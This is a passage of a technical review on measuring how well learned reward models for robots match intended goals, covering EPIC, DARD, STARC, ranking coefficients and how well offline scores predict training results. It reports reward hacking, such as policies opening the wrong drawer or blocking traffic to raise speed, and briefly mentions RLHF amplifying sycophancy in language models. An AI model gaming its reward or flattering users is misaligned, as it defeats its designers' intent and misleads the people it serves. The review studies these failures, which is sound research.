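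For the three learned rewards, a small EPIC distance predicted good behaviour, and it still did after the team moved the wall and trained new policies. The reward fitted to demonstrations is a relearning failure of the kind McKinney and colleagues describe. The policy trained alongside it scored −5.4, so the reward would have seemed fine to anyone watching that policy, but the EPIC distance revealed the problem. McKinney and colleagues also used EPIC to track a reward as it was learned from comparisons in a small grid world. After 400,000 steps, the reward started moving away from the true one.

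The mirage reward matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and expert moves almost never do, so with data from only one of them, the worst reward in the table looks like the best. The mixture reveals the flaw because the expert moves lead around the wall and the random moves then stray from the path. Similarly, in the case of the spoon behind the head, a team that collects only sensible feeding attempts would get a small EPIC distance because its data leaves out the positions where the rewards differ.

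### DARD: only moves the robot could make

EPIC's first step requires the reward for jumps between random pairs of states, and most of these jumps are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network trained on ordinary movements could give teleporting almost any score. EPIC counts any error in that score, even though no policy could exploit it.

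Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a simulator, or a learned model of the environment, to predict where each possible action leads. It replaces the random destinations with these predicted ones:

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + average of [γR(s′, S″) − R(s, S′) − γR(S′, S″)]

Here S′ is a state the robot could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term can still include a move that isn't quite possible, but not a jump across the room. The correlation and the square root are the same as in EPIC.

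Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on Reacher, the task with a two-jointed arm. A policy trained on the true reward achieved a return of 82.4.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for possible moves, random for impossible ones | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

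DARD ranked the two learned rewards correctly, while EPIC reversed them. But the DARD distances, 0.050 and 0.064, were close for such a large difference in behaviour. In the paper's other task, moving through a crowd of bouncing balls, a reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 trained a policy that did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward. So DARD can help rank rewards for one task, but no fixed distance separates good rewards from bad ones.

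DARD also has trouble with a common kind of robot reward. If a reward depends only on the new state, such as the negative distance to a target, the formula reduces to that state's reward minus the average reward of the states the robot could have reached instead. When an arm moves a millimetre per step, the states it can reach have nearly equal rewards, so noise in the network can outweigh the real differences. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), both EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data contain only a small share of the possible moves, which is likely for recordings from a real robot.

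### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues developed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances meant to be small exactly when replacing one reward with the other does little harm.

**Canonicalise.** Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its average return from state s. The canonical reward for action a is

C(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

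This is how much the robot gains by taking action a once before following the fixed policy. Shaping cancels out because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s). Averaging over next states removes the other harmless change, which is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes.

**Normalise.** Divide each canonical reward by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares.

**Measure.** Calculate the distance between the two results. With ordinary straight-line distance it runs from 0 to 2.

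The guarantee covers every pair of policies, A and B, where B scores at least as high as A under the learned reward. Let d be the STARC distance, and W the difference between the highest and lowest average intended return that any policy can get. Switching from A to B never loses more than U × W × d of intended return, and for at least one such pair it loses at least L × W × d. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that at least one such switch would lose a lot of intended return.

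EPIC has no such lower bound. Its upper bound depends on the size of individual rewards, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that any distance with both of their bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

The guarantee applies to one environment at a time. In the earlier tray example, one reward is for standing cups and the other is for toppled cups. If the two are otherwise identical, their STARC distance is 0 on the smooth table, but they favour opposite behaviour on the rough table. A team that wants to use a reward in several kitchens would have to measure the distance in each.

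To compare the three methods, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and checked how closely each distance tracked regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Measuring size and distance with absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The rewards were random functions, not trained networks, so they were as reliable for impossible moves as for possible ones, and the experiment didn't test the problem DARD was designed to solve.

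STARC was less accurate on Reacher, where the distance has to be estimated from samples because the states are continuous. A shaped version of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from the true reward, but its estimated distance was about 0.90. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order is right, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would reject a reward that is equivalent to the true one.

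### The missing intended reward

All three distances require the intended reward, which a team with a real robot doesn't have. They can still be used on benchmarks, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as particularly suitable for datasets that include true rewards. If a learning method recovers known rewards in many simulated tasks, there is reason to trust the method, but not proof that the reward it learned in someone's real kitchen is right.

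As another workaround, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a large set of human data and comparing other rewards with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the intended reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the intended one. But on a real robot, nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from the intended reward, and a stand-in fitted to people's comparisons may contain the same errors as the new reward.

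### Comparing rankings instead

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of rollouts in place of the intended reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a Kendall correlation between that ranking and the order of the returns, with an adjustment for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

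People can also rank gambles. Suppose a self-driving car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. When this gamble is ranked along with recordings of a safe trip, a parked car and a crash, people and the reward agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. With only the three recordings, the coefficient would have been 1. The gamble shows that the penalty for a crash is too small, and any penalty larger than 90 would correct the order.

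Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the rollouts in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. Otherwise, a bonus for starting near the plate could reverse the ranking of a pair.

The team tested whether the coefficient helps engineers by asking 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent has to eat and drink. Participants picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time with only the reward functions, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The paper reports the gain as a 41% higher success rate.

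A program produced the ranking from the task's true measure of success, though the participants believed it came from an expert. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but not how well it works with rankings made by people. The ranking covered 12 rollouts, and in this grid world coefficients from 12 rollouts closely matched those from 1,200. Twelve might not be enough for a robot arm in a kitchen, which can fail in many more ways.

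### From a test to a training loss

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used human judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function, six of them with the coefficient shown and five without it. Policies trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, so the team looked for a way to automate the process.

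A learning algorithm can't easily maximise the coefficient itself, because it doesn't change until a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces it with a smooth approximation:

loss = 1 − average of [y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the learned returns of the two rollouts, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises.

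Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley-Terry loss mainly on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the model scores the rejected rollout 10 points above the preferred one, the usual loss is about 10 and has a large gradient, so training changes the model strongly to correct the error. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss for that pair is close to its maximum of 2 and has a gradient near zero, so the pair barely changes the model. This limits the effect of mistaken answers, but it could also limit the effect of a correct answer that contradicts everything else the model has learned, such as a single comparison that shows the spoon behind the head.

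Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong answers don't change the best solution, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof applies as α grows without limit, when the loss becomes a step function with no useful gradient for learning. It also covers only the pairs people judged, so a reward that fits all of them but fails elsewhere still counts as optimal.

In Lunar Lander, Reacher and a hopping task, Soft-TAC scored slightly higher than the usual loss, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The gain was clearest in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the aim was to learn a preference for speed. The fastest laps averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with the usual loss. The simple reward model could not fit some of the comparisons, and under the usual loss these cancelled the effect of the others. A team that trains on Soft-TAC needs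 separate comparisons to test the result, since the coefficient on the training pairs will be high by design.

### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest set of questions that would show whether a robot's preferences match its tester's. They assume that the robot's and tester's rewards are weighted sums of the same features and that the robot always acts optimally under its own reward. Each correct answer then rules out some weights the robot could have. Many questions are redundant. For example, if the number of spilled nuts is a feature, a robot that prefers no spilled nuts to one must also prefer one to two.

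In a grid world with an island, the tester's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. The tester needs only two questions: whether the robot would rather finish than visit more land cells, and whether it prefers land to water. If the assumptions hold, any robot that answers both correctly is provably aligned in that grid.

The team also tried the method on a driving simulation, with a simulated person who answered 100 questions about pairs of trajectories. One test kept only six of those questions and still correctly classified every reward function as aligned or not. In a pilot with answers from real people, accuracy was 72%.

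The short test depends heavily on the shared features. If a robot's reward also depends on a feature the tester left out, the robot can answer every question correctly even though its reward differs from the intended one.

### What researchers have tried with video

Of these methods, published experiments have applied only EPIC to reward models with camera input. The tests of DARD, STARC, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, Soft-TAC and Value Alignment Verification used rewards computed from state measurements, such as positions and speeds, even when people judged video clips.

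EPIC is easier to use with images than DARD or STARC. If a reward depends only on the current image, its canonical form is the score minus the average score, so EPIC becomes an ordinary correlation and the impossible jumps no longer affect the result. DARD would need a model that predicts the camera image after every possible action, which Wulfe and colleagues left to future work. STARC would need the average return of a fixed policy from each situation. It is not obvious how to apply any of the three to a reward model that gives one grade to a whole video.

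*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) showed that EPIC can work without a known reward. The team trained a simulated humanoid using rewards from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Since there was no true reward to compare against, people labelled whether images showed the goal, and the team measured the EPIC distance between CLIP's scores and these labels. The distance correlated well with how the trained policies performed, although only one person, a member of the team, judged that performance.

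*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) used EPIC both to train a video reward model and to test it. On recordings of a real robot assembling furniture, the model's distance from the reference was 0.07, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for three other methods. The reference was labels for the stage of the task, and the model had trained on the same kind of label, so the result shows that it learned the labels but doesn't show that they express what a person wants. On four simulated tasks, the distances from a hand-written reward were between 0.47 and 0.54. The distance of 0.54 was for pushing an object and means a correlation of only about 0.42. Policies trained on that learned reward still did better than policies trained on the hand-written one, so rejecting the model for its large distance would have been a mistake.

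More recent work is still mostly done in simulation. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures EPIC over 2,000 observations, half from random behaviour and half from a trained policy, a mixture much like the one that revealed the mirage. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) and *Rewarding DINO* (2026) also compare image-based rewards with known rewards in simulation. *Rewarding DINO* also trains policies on its rewards.

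The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would be easy to apply to video, since it needs only returns and a person's ranking. Tian and colleagues did nearly this when they compared the order of video-based returns with RoboArena's human scores. Soft-TAC could replace the preference loss in a model such as Robometer. Value Alignment Verification would be much harder to adapt, because a video model's features are the internal activations of a large network, and a person writing the questions can't know what they are.

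## Do better scores on stored videos mean better robot behaviour?

When reward models differ a lot in quality, the ones that score stored videos more accurately usually train better policies. But among fairly good models, the most accurate one on stored videos often doesn't train the best policy. Teams would like to choose a reward model using stored videos because this doesn't require a robot or a person to reset the scene, as every training run on a real robot does.

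### Where accuracy carried over to training

The strongest correlation between grading accuracy and policy performance, 0.83, comes from RoboReward (Lee et al.). In Robomimic, a set of simulated arm tasks, the researchers trained a VLM to grade attempts from 1 to 5 and saved several versions during training. They measured how accurately each version and the original VLM graded held-out attempts, then used the grades from each to train policies in three tasks.

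These versions all came from one design and ranged from a VLM with no reward training to a finished grader. The study therefore shows that training a grader further is worthwhile, but it doesn't test a choice between two finished models with different designs.

The team also trained a real arm with DSRL, a method that several later studies also use. Many robot policies produce an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. DSRL leaves such a policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the starting numbers. Each attempt received one reward at the end, from a person (1 for success, 0 otherwise), RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, and the table gives success rates over 20 trials.

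| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards produced on the first task and 88% on the second. Gemini produced 7% and 44%. RoboReward also had the lower error on RoboRewardBench (0.67, compared with 0.91 for Gemini), so the model that scored stored videos more accurately also led to more improvement on both tasks. With only two models, though, the benchmark and training rankings had an even chance of matching by luck. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel, an error that may help explain its poor result on the first task.

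*Grana* compares four reward sources on two tasks that its reward model had not trained on. Policies trained with sources that had lower error across 50 unfamiliar tasks did better than the others or equally well. With the best source, the robot inserted a star in 13 of 20 trials and moved a tube to a rack in 8 of 12, compared with 10 and 5 for the runner-up. A difference of three successes could easily arise by chance between two equally good policies, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

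### A small offline gap and a large difference in training

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, tested whether the gains from their training recipe carried over to policies. They took versions of the reward model trained on simulated LIBERO data, with and without comparisons and failures, and used them to train policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, five times for each reward. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on both comparisons and failures, which had also ranked unseen attempts best. They needed between a quarter and a half as much experience as policies trained with a plain success reward.

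The team chose these two tasks because a policy trained with a plain success reward eventually solves them almost every time. The comparison therefore measures how fast a policy learns. It is less informative about whether a reward eventually leads to the wrong behaviour, the failure Tien and colleagues found.

Robometer and RoboReward 4B each provided the rewards for training a policy on a real arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. Training started from π₀, a general robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover it with the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

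These gaps look large compared with the offline results, where the models' rank correlations with human quality labels were 0.64 and 0.50. Part of the explanation is that the reward model was also used to detect success, which ended the attempt or moved the robot to the next stage. During training, RoboReward's success detections were right 6 times and wrong 45 times, while all 18 of Robometer's were right.

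Wrongly declaring success harms training because of how the team combined the rewards. The robot received −1 at every step before success and 0 at success, plus the model's score between 0 and 1. If the score averages 0.4, an attempt that runs to the 240-step limit loses about 0.6 × 240 = 144 in total, ignoring discounting. If the model wrongly declares success after 50 steps, the attempt loses only about 30, so training reinforces whatever the robot was doing at that moment. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot handled the wrong object, or dropped the corn near the pot instead of in it. The policy trained on its scores later dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

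RoboReward had done much better in its own developers' experiments. They used the larger model to grade each attempt once, at the end. Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to score partial videos and to stop attempts, on a cluttered table with more objects that the model could confuse. A single offline score can't predict both results, because accuracy on finished attempts matters most in the developers' experiments, while false reports of success partway through an attempt matter most in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

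The same team found a similar mismatch when they used reward models to select training examples. Each method searched recordings of a robot doing five tasks in random order and picked the 100 clips that best matched an instruction. Some of the other methods found many clips of the right task, but the policies trained on their selections rarely succeeded because more of those clips showed failed or clumsy attempts. On average, Robometer's selections led to success rates 4.5 times as high as the best alternative's, and most of that difference would not have shown up in a count of relevant clips.

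### Four sources of failures, tested on a robot

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (November 2026) compares offline scores with robot training more directly. Its main question is which recordings of failures are worth collecting for a reward model. The tasks were putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, removing a lid, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

| Source | How the team got failures | Recordings collected per task | Recordings per task behind the reward used in training |
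|---|---|---|---|
| Guided arm | An operator moves the arm through a failure, and the robot replays it | 5 | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | π₀ attempts the task | 20 | 10 |
| Human video | A person fails at the task by hand | 20 | 10 |
| Simulation | A program spoils a successful attempt in a virtual copy of the scene | 30 | 10 |

The guided arm takes the most work per recording. Simulation takes the least once someone has built the scene, because a program can make the robot drop an object early, miss the target or leave the gripper open, and can label the results automatically. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on each source and kept the successful demonstrations fixed, so the copies differed mainly in the failures in their training data.

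For the offline test, people graded 250 rollouts, 50 per task, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The test measured the Kendall correlation between these grades and the reward model's average score for each rollout, and the AUROC for telling successes from the rest. Five recordings per task from any source improved Robometer on both measures. Recordings of the guided arm helped most, and human video improved the ranking more than rollouts of the robot's own policy did.

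More recordings did not reliably help. Ten policy rollouts per task were as useful as five guided failures, but twenty left the reward model worse than no fine-tuning. Up to ten simulated failures per task helped, but 25 to 30 also left the model worse than the original. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of extra data and extra training. With five simulated failures per task, plain untextured graphics worked as well as a realistic reconstruction of the scene, but with ten, only the realistic version improved the reward model.

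The team then trained π₀ with DSRL on three of the tasks, using the original Robometer and the four fine-tuned copies. They tested each policy in 20 trials, in random order, and the evaluator did not know which reward had trained it. Average success was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned ones. The guided arm had the highest average, but the range among the fine-tuned rewards was only 36 to 44 successes in 60 trials, too close to show that one source is better than another.

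Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For removing the lid, training on the original reward led to 80% success, and training on the fine-tuned ones led to between 70% and 100%. For stacking cups, π₀ succeeded 45% of the time before training and 5% after training on the original reward. That scene contained cups that were already stacked, and Robometer gave it a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. The robot would have kept that score if it left the cups alone, but could have lost it by trying the task and knocking them over. This may be why training made the policy worse, although the paper doesn't test the explanation.

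The pouring task shows that one video can mislead someone choosing a reward model. In a failed attempt that a person graded 0.4, the original Robometer's score rose to 0.77 as the cup moved. The copy trained on simulated failures made nearly the same mistake. Yet the policy trained on the copy's scores succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the policy trained on the original's.

The study's last research question was whether the offline measures predicted the training results. Five rewards and three tasks gave 15 pairs of an offline score and a success rate. The correlation with success was 0.40 for the ranking measure (p = 0.139) and 0.24 for AUROC (p = 0.391). A p-value of 0.139 means that, if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still appear about 14% of the time. If the 15 pairs were independent, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible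 with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76. The offline scores were therefore too weak a guide for a team to rely on when choosing among these rewards, though the study doesn't show that they are useless.

The offline measures did identify the worst case. The original Robometer on cup stacking was the only reward that did badly both offline and on the robot. The paper concludes that offline tests can catch a broken reward but don't reliably rank good ones.

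Several features of the design could have weakened the correlation. For each source, the team chose the amount of data and the training run that had scored best on the same 250 rollouts, so copies with poor offline scores were never used to train a robot. Those rollouts came from two other policies, π₀.₅ and MolmoAct2, and the reward model may have been more or less accurate on π₀'s behaviour. The team trained only one policy per task with each reward, so chance variation in training also affected the results.

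### Can the reward train a second policy?

All these experiments test a reward on one round of training. In the stricter retraining test, a new policy trains from scratch on the finished reward. This test exposed the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues describe. They call the new policy the relearner. They call the earlier policy, which trains alongside the reward, the sampler because it supplies the behaviour that people compare.

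A robot might learn to pour nuts into a cup from people's comparisons of its attempts. At first, people compare attempts that miss the cup with attempts that reach it, and later they compare nearly perfect pours. If the later comparisons dominate the data, the final reward may be very good at distinguishing pours that differ by a few spilled nuts, but give almost random scores to an arm that hasn't yet found the cup. This doesn't affect the first policy, because it learned to reach the cup under an earlier version of the reward. But a new policy trained on the final reward has to start in the situations where the scores are almost random.

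The team found this pattern in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They fixed the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of questions, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training improved the samplers but made the new policies worse. In one example from the longest setting, the comparisons were concentrated on fast running, and few covered the stages between poor and good behaviour. The team suspects that the reward had overfitted to the fast runs. Anyone judging these rewards by the sampler's performance would have preferred the ones that were worst for training new policies.

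Averaging several reward networks helped in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers rarely visited the outer room, so a single network sometimes gave a high reward there by accident, and some relearners then earned almost none of the intended reward. Averaging five networks partly cancelled out these errors, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so the original training run would not have revealed the benefit. Both environments are simple, and the team warns that the remedies may not work on larger problems.

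Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, applied the retraining test to rewards that start from a hand-written formula. Their method adds a learned correction g to the formula. In each round it trains a policy on the current reward, and someone compares that policy's rollouts with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The correction then minimises

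loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)²

The first average discourages any change to the scores of pairs that the original formula already ranked correctly. The second covers pairs that the formula ranked wrongly and discourages raising the preferred rollout's score, so the method mostly lowers the score of the rejected one. In a simulated traffic task, the formula rewarded average speed, and the automated cars learned to block a slip road so that motorway traffic could go faster. The repair lowers the reward for blocking and leaves most of the formula unchanged.

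The team then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. In traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, these policies came close to the best achievable performance. In the first two tasks, performance held steady or improved when training ran longer than it had during the repair process. In insulin dosing, performance eventually got worse with much longer training, so the repaired reward still contained an error that the policy took longer to exploit.

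Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair process. That may avoid the deterioration, but only if training stops before the policy learns to exploit the remaining flaw. None of the tasks involved a robot arm, and a program simulated all the preferences, but the insulin result still shows that a reward can pass the retraining test at one training length and fail at another.

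### Why the findings differ

The range of reward models explains much of the difference between a correlation of 0.83 and one of 0.40. Suppose four reward models have these results:

| Reward model | Offline error | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 75% |
| C | 0.5 | 65% |
| D | 1.6 | 5% |

Across all four models, the correlation between accuracy and success is 0.96, almost entirely because D is bad at both. Among A, B and C, the correlation is −0.33. A team could safely use the offline scores to reject D, but would choose the wrong model if it picked the one with the lowest error. Lee and colleagues' simulation included a model like D, the VLM with no reward training. *The Right Kind of Wrong* mostly compares models like A, B and C, after choosing the best version of each offline.

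The number of tasks also matters, because pooling tasks of different difficulty can hide a relationship between video scores and robot behaviour that holds within each task. It can also create a relationship that holds in none of them. The 15 pairs in *The Right Kind of Wrong* mix an easy task with a hard one. A mediocre reward may be enough for removing a lid, where π₀ needs little help, while a better reward may still fail to produce a precise stack. With five rewards per task, the study is too small to show whether pooling had either effect.

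A robot is more likely to run into the reward's errors when it trains for longer and its policy is freer to change. The robot experiments lasted 6,000 to 10,000 steps, and DSRL only steers a policy that already behaves sensibly. Both limits make it harder to reach behaviour as strange as the spinning arms in Tien and colleagues' study, where policies started from scratch and trained for a million steps. Good results from a short run with a steered policy are therefore weak evidence that a long run with a freer policy would also go well.

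Starting from a sensible policy doesn't guarantee that a robot will avoid a reward model's errors. In the cup-stacking result, Robometer's error was present in the first image, so the robot didn't have to discover anything unusual to be affected by it.

### Why policy success doesn't isolate the reward

In Lee and colleagues' monkey task, the robot succeeded only 75% of the time even when humans gave the rewards. A reward model can't have caused those failures, so RoboReward's 50% success rate looks better compared with 75% than it does on its own.

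People may also supply part of the reward. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, a person marked whether each attempt had succeeded, and Robometer supplied only the progress score. In Liang and colleagues' online experiments, the reward model supplied both. A model that often labels failed attempts as successes could do well in the first set-up and fail in the second.

The form of the score also matters. Lee and colleagues chose grades over success labels based on simulations in which a learned progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal.

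Researchers can remove some of these influences by training on a fixed set of recordings and changing only the reward labels. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the reward model DiTaR this way, using 150 demonstrations of three real tasks and the same learning algorithm throughout. Over 30 trials, the policy trained on DiTaR's labels succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for ReWiND and 26.7% and 16.7% for two rewards based on video prediction. The robot collected no new data, so none of the rewards could benefit by leading it to more useful experience.

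The algorithm in that experiment, Implicit Q-Learning, largely copies recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. In the version that Liang and colleagues used, each action has the weight

exp(A / β)

where A is how much better the action seems than the usual one in that situation, and β sets how selective the policy is. With β = 1, an action that seems better by 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as a typical one. An action that nobody recorded has no weight at all, however highly the reward model would score it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also protects a flawed reward from the optimisation that would expose it.

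Even with fixed data, the choice of discount factor can favour one reward over another. Liang and colleagues trained a small robot arm on a mixture of good and failed recordings, and tried three discount factors for each reward. Robometer worked best at 0.9, where rewards more than a few dozen steps away have almost no weight. At that setting, a reward given only at the end of the task has little effect on early actions, so a comparison at 0.9 alone would have favoured Robometer. The team reported the best result for each reward, and Robometer's average success rate was still 2.4 times that of the best alternative.

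A success rate also doesn't measure how a policy fails, so it can rise during training while a particular harmful failure, such as opening the wrong drawer, becomes more common.

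## Can harmful effects of a reward be predicted before training?

Researchers can sometimes predict whether training will make a particular harmful behaviour more common. They run the starting policy and compare the reward model's scores for that behaviour with its scores for the policy's other behaviour. Predicting the size of the increase is harder. The main evidence comes from CriticHack, in which Luo and colleagues used drawer videos to show that Robometer's scores hardly depend on which drawer an instruction names. They also trained policies on Robometer's scores to see how this weakness affects a robot's behaviour.

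### More successes and more wrong drawers

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. In simulation, a program sorted every rollout into three classes. A rollout was a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It was a wrong-object failure if the robot didn't do that but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The remaining rollouts were "other failures", and in most of them the robot made little progress.

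The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts, with one reward at the end of each. The team tested every trained policy on the same 512 simulated trials.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
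| RoboReward 8B's grade | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's measure of task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase, 1.6 points, has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the completion reward may not have changed the wrong-object rate. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. After three more runs with each of these two rewards, training with Robometer had increased the wrong-object rate by 8.3 points more than training with the completion reward (p = 0.0002). The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

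Someone who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27%. That rise overstates the improvement, because about half of the additional successes across the eight Robometer runs also opened the upper drawer.

The effect carried over to a real robot. The team built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained on completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the Robometer and completion policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain. But each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with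 3 to 5 times for the completion policies.

### How a good AUROC hid the problem

On the starting policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, so it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. The 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. The overall figure is an average over the two groups, weighted by their size:

0.850 = (72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914

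Robometer was barely better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-object failures (AUROC 0.539), but very good at telling them from other failures (0.914). The wrong-object comparison has a weight of only 17% in the overall AUROC, so the overall figure would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

Robometer did worse with a second starting policy, which had already been trained on learned rewards and was used with a different cabinet layout. Its AUROC was 0.813 across all rollouts in that part of the study, but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures, which means it usually scored wrong-drawer rollouts above successful ones. Of its 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

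Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of failure would reveal such errors, but it would not be enough to predict the effect of training. With the first starting policy, Robometer gave successes slightly higher scores than wrong-object failures on average, and training still made both more common.

### Which behaviour becomes more common

The prediction comes from a simplified account of training, in which the policy maximises

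average reward − β × distance from the starting policy

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p / p₀) over the new policy's rollouts. Here p is a rollout's probability under the new policy and p₀ is its probability under the starting policy. A large β keeps the new policy close to the starting one, so optimisation is weak.

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. This requires r − β log(p / p₀) to be the same for every rollout, where r is the rollout's reward. Rearranging gives

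p is proportional to p₀ × exp(r / β)

Training therefore reweights the rollouts the policy already produces, making higher-scoring ones more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

When β is large, exp(r / β) is close to 1 + r / β. The share of any class of rollouts is then multiplied by about

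(1 + class mean / β) / (1 + overall mean / β)

This is above 1 exactly when the class's mean score is higher than the mean over all rollouts, which was 0.32 in the drawer task. The table gives the new shares for β = 1.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | exp(score) | Share × exp(score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 32.6 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 25.9 | 18% |
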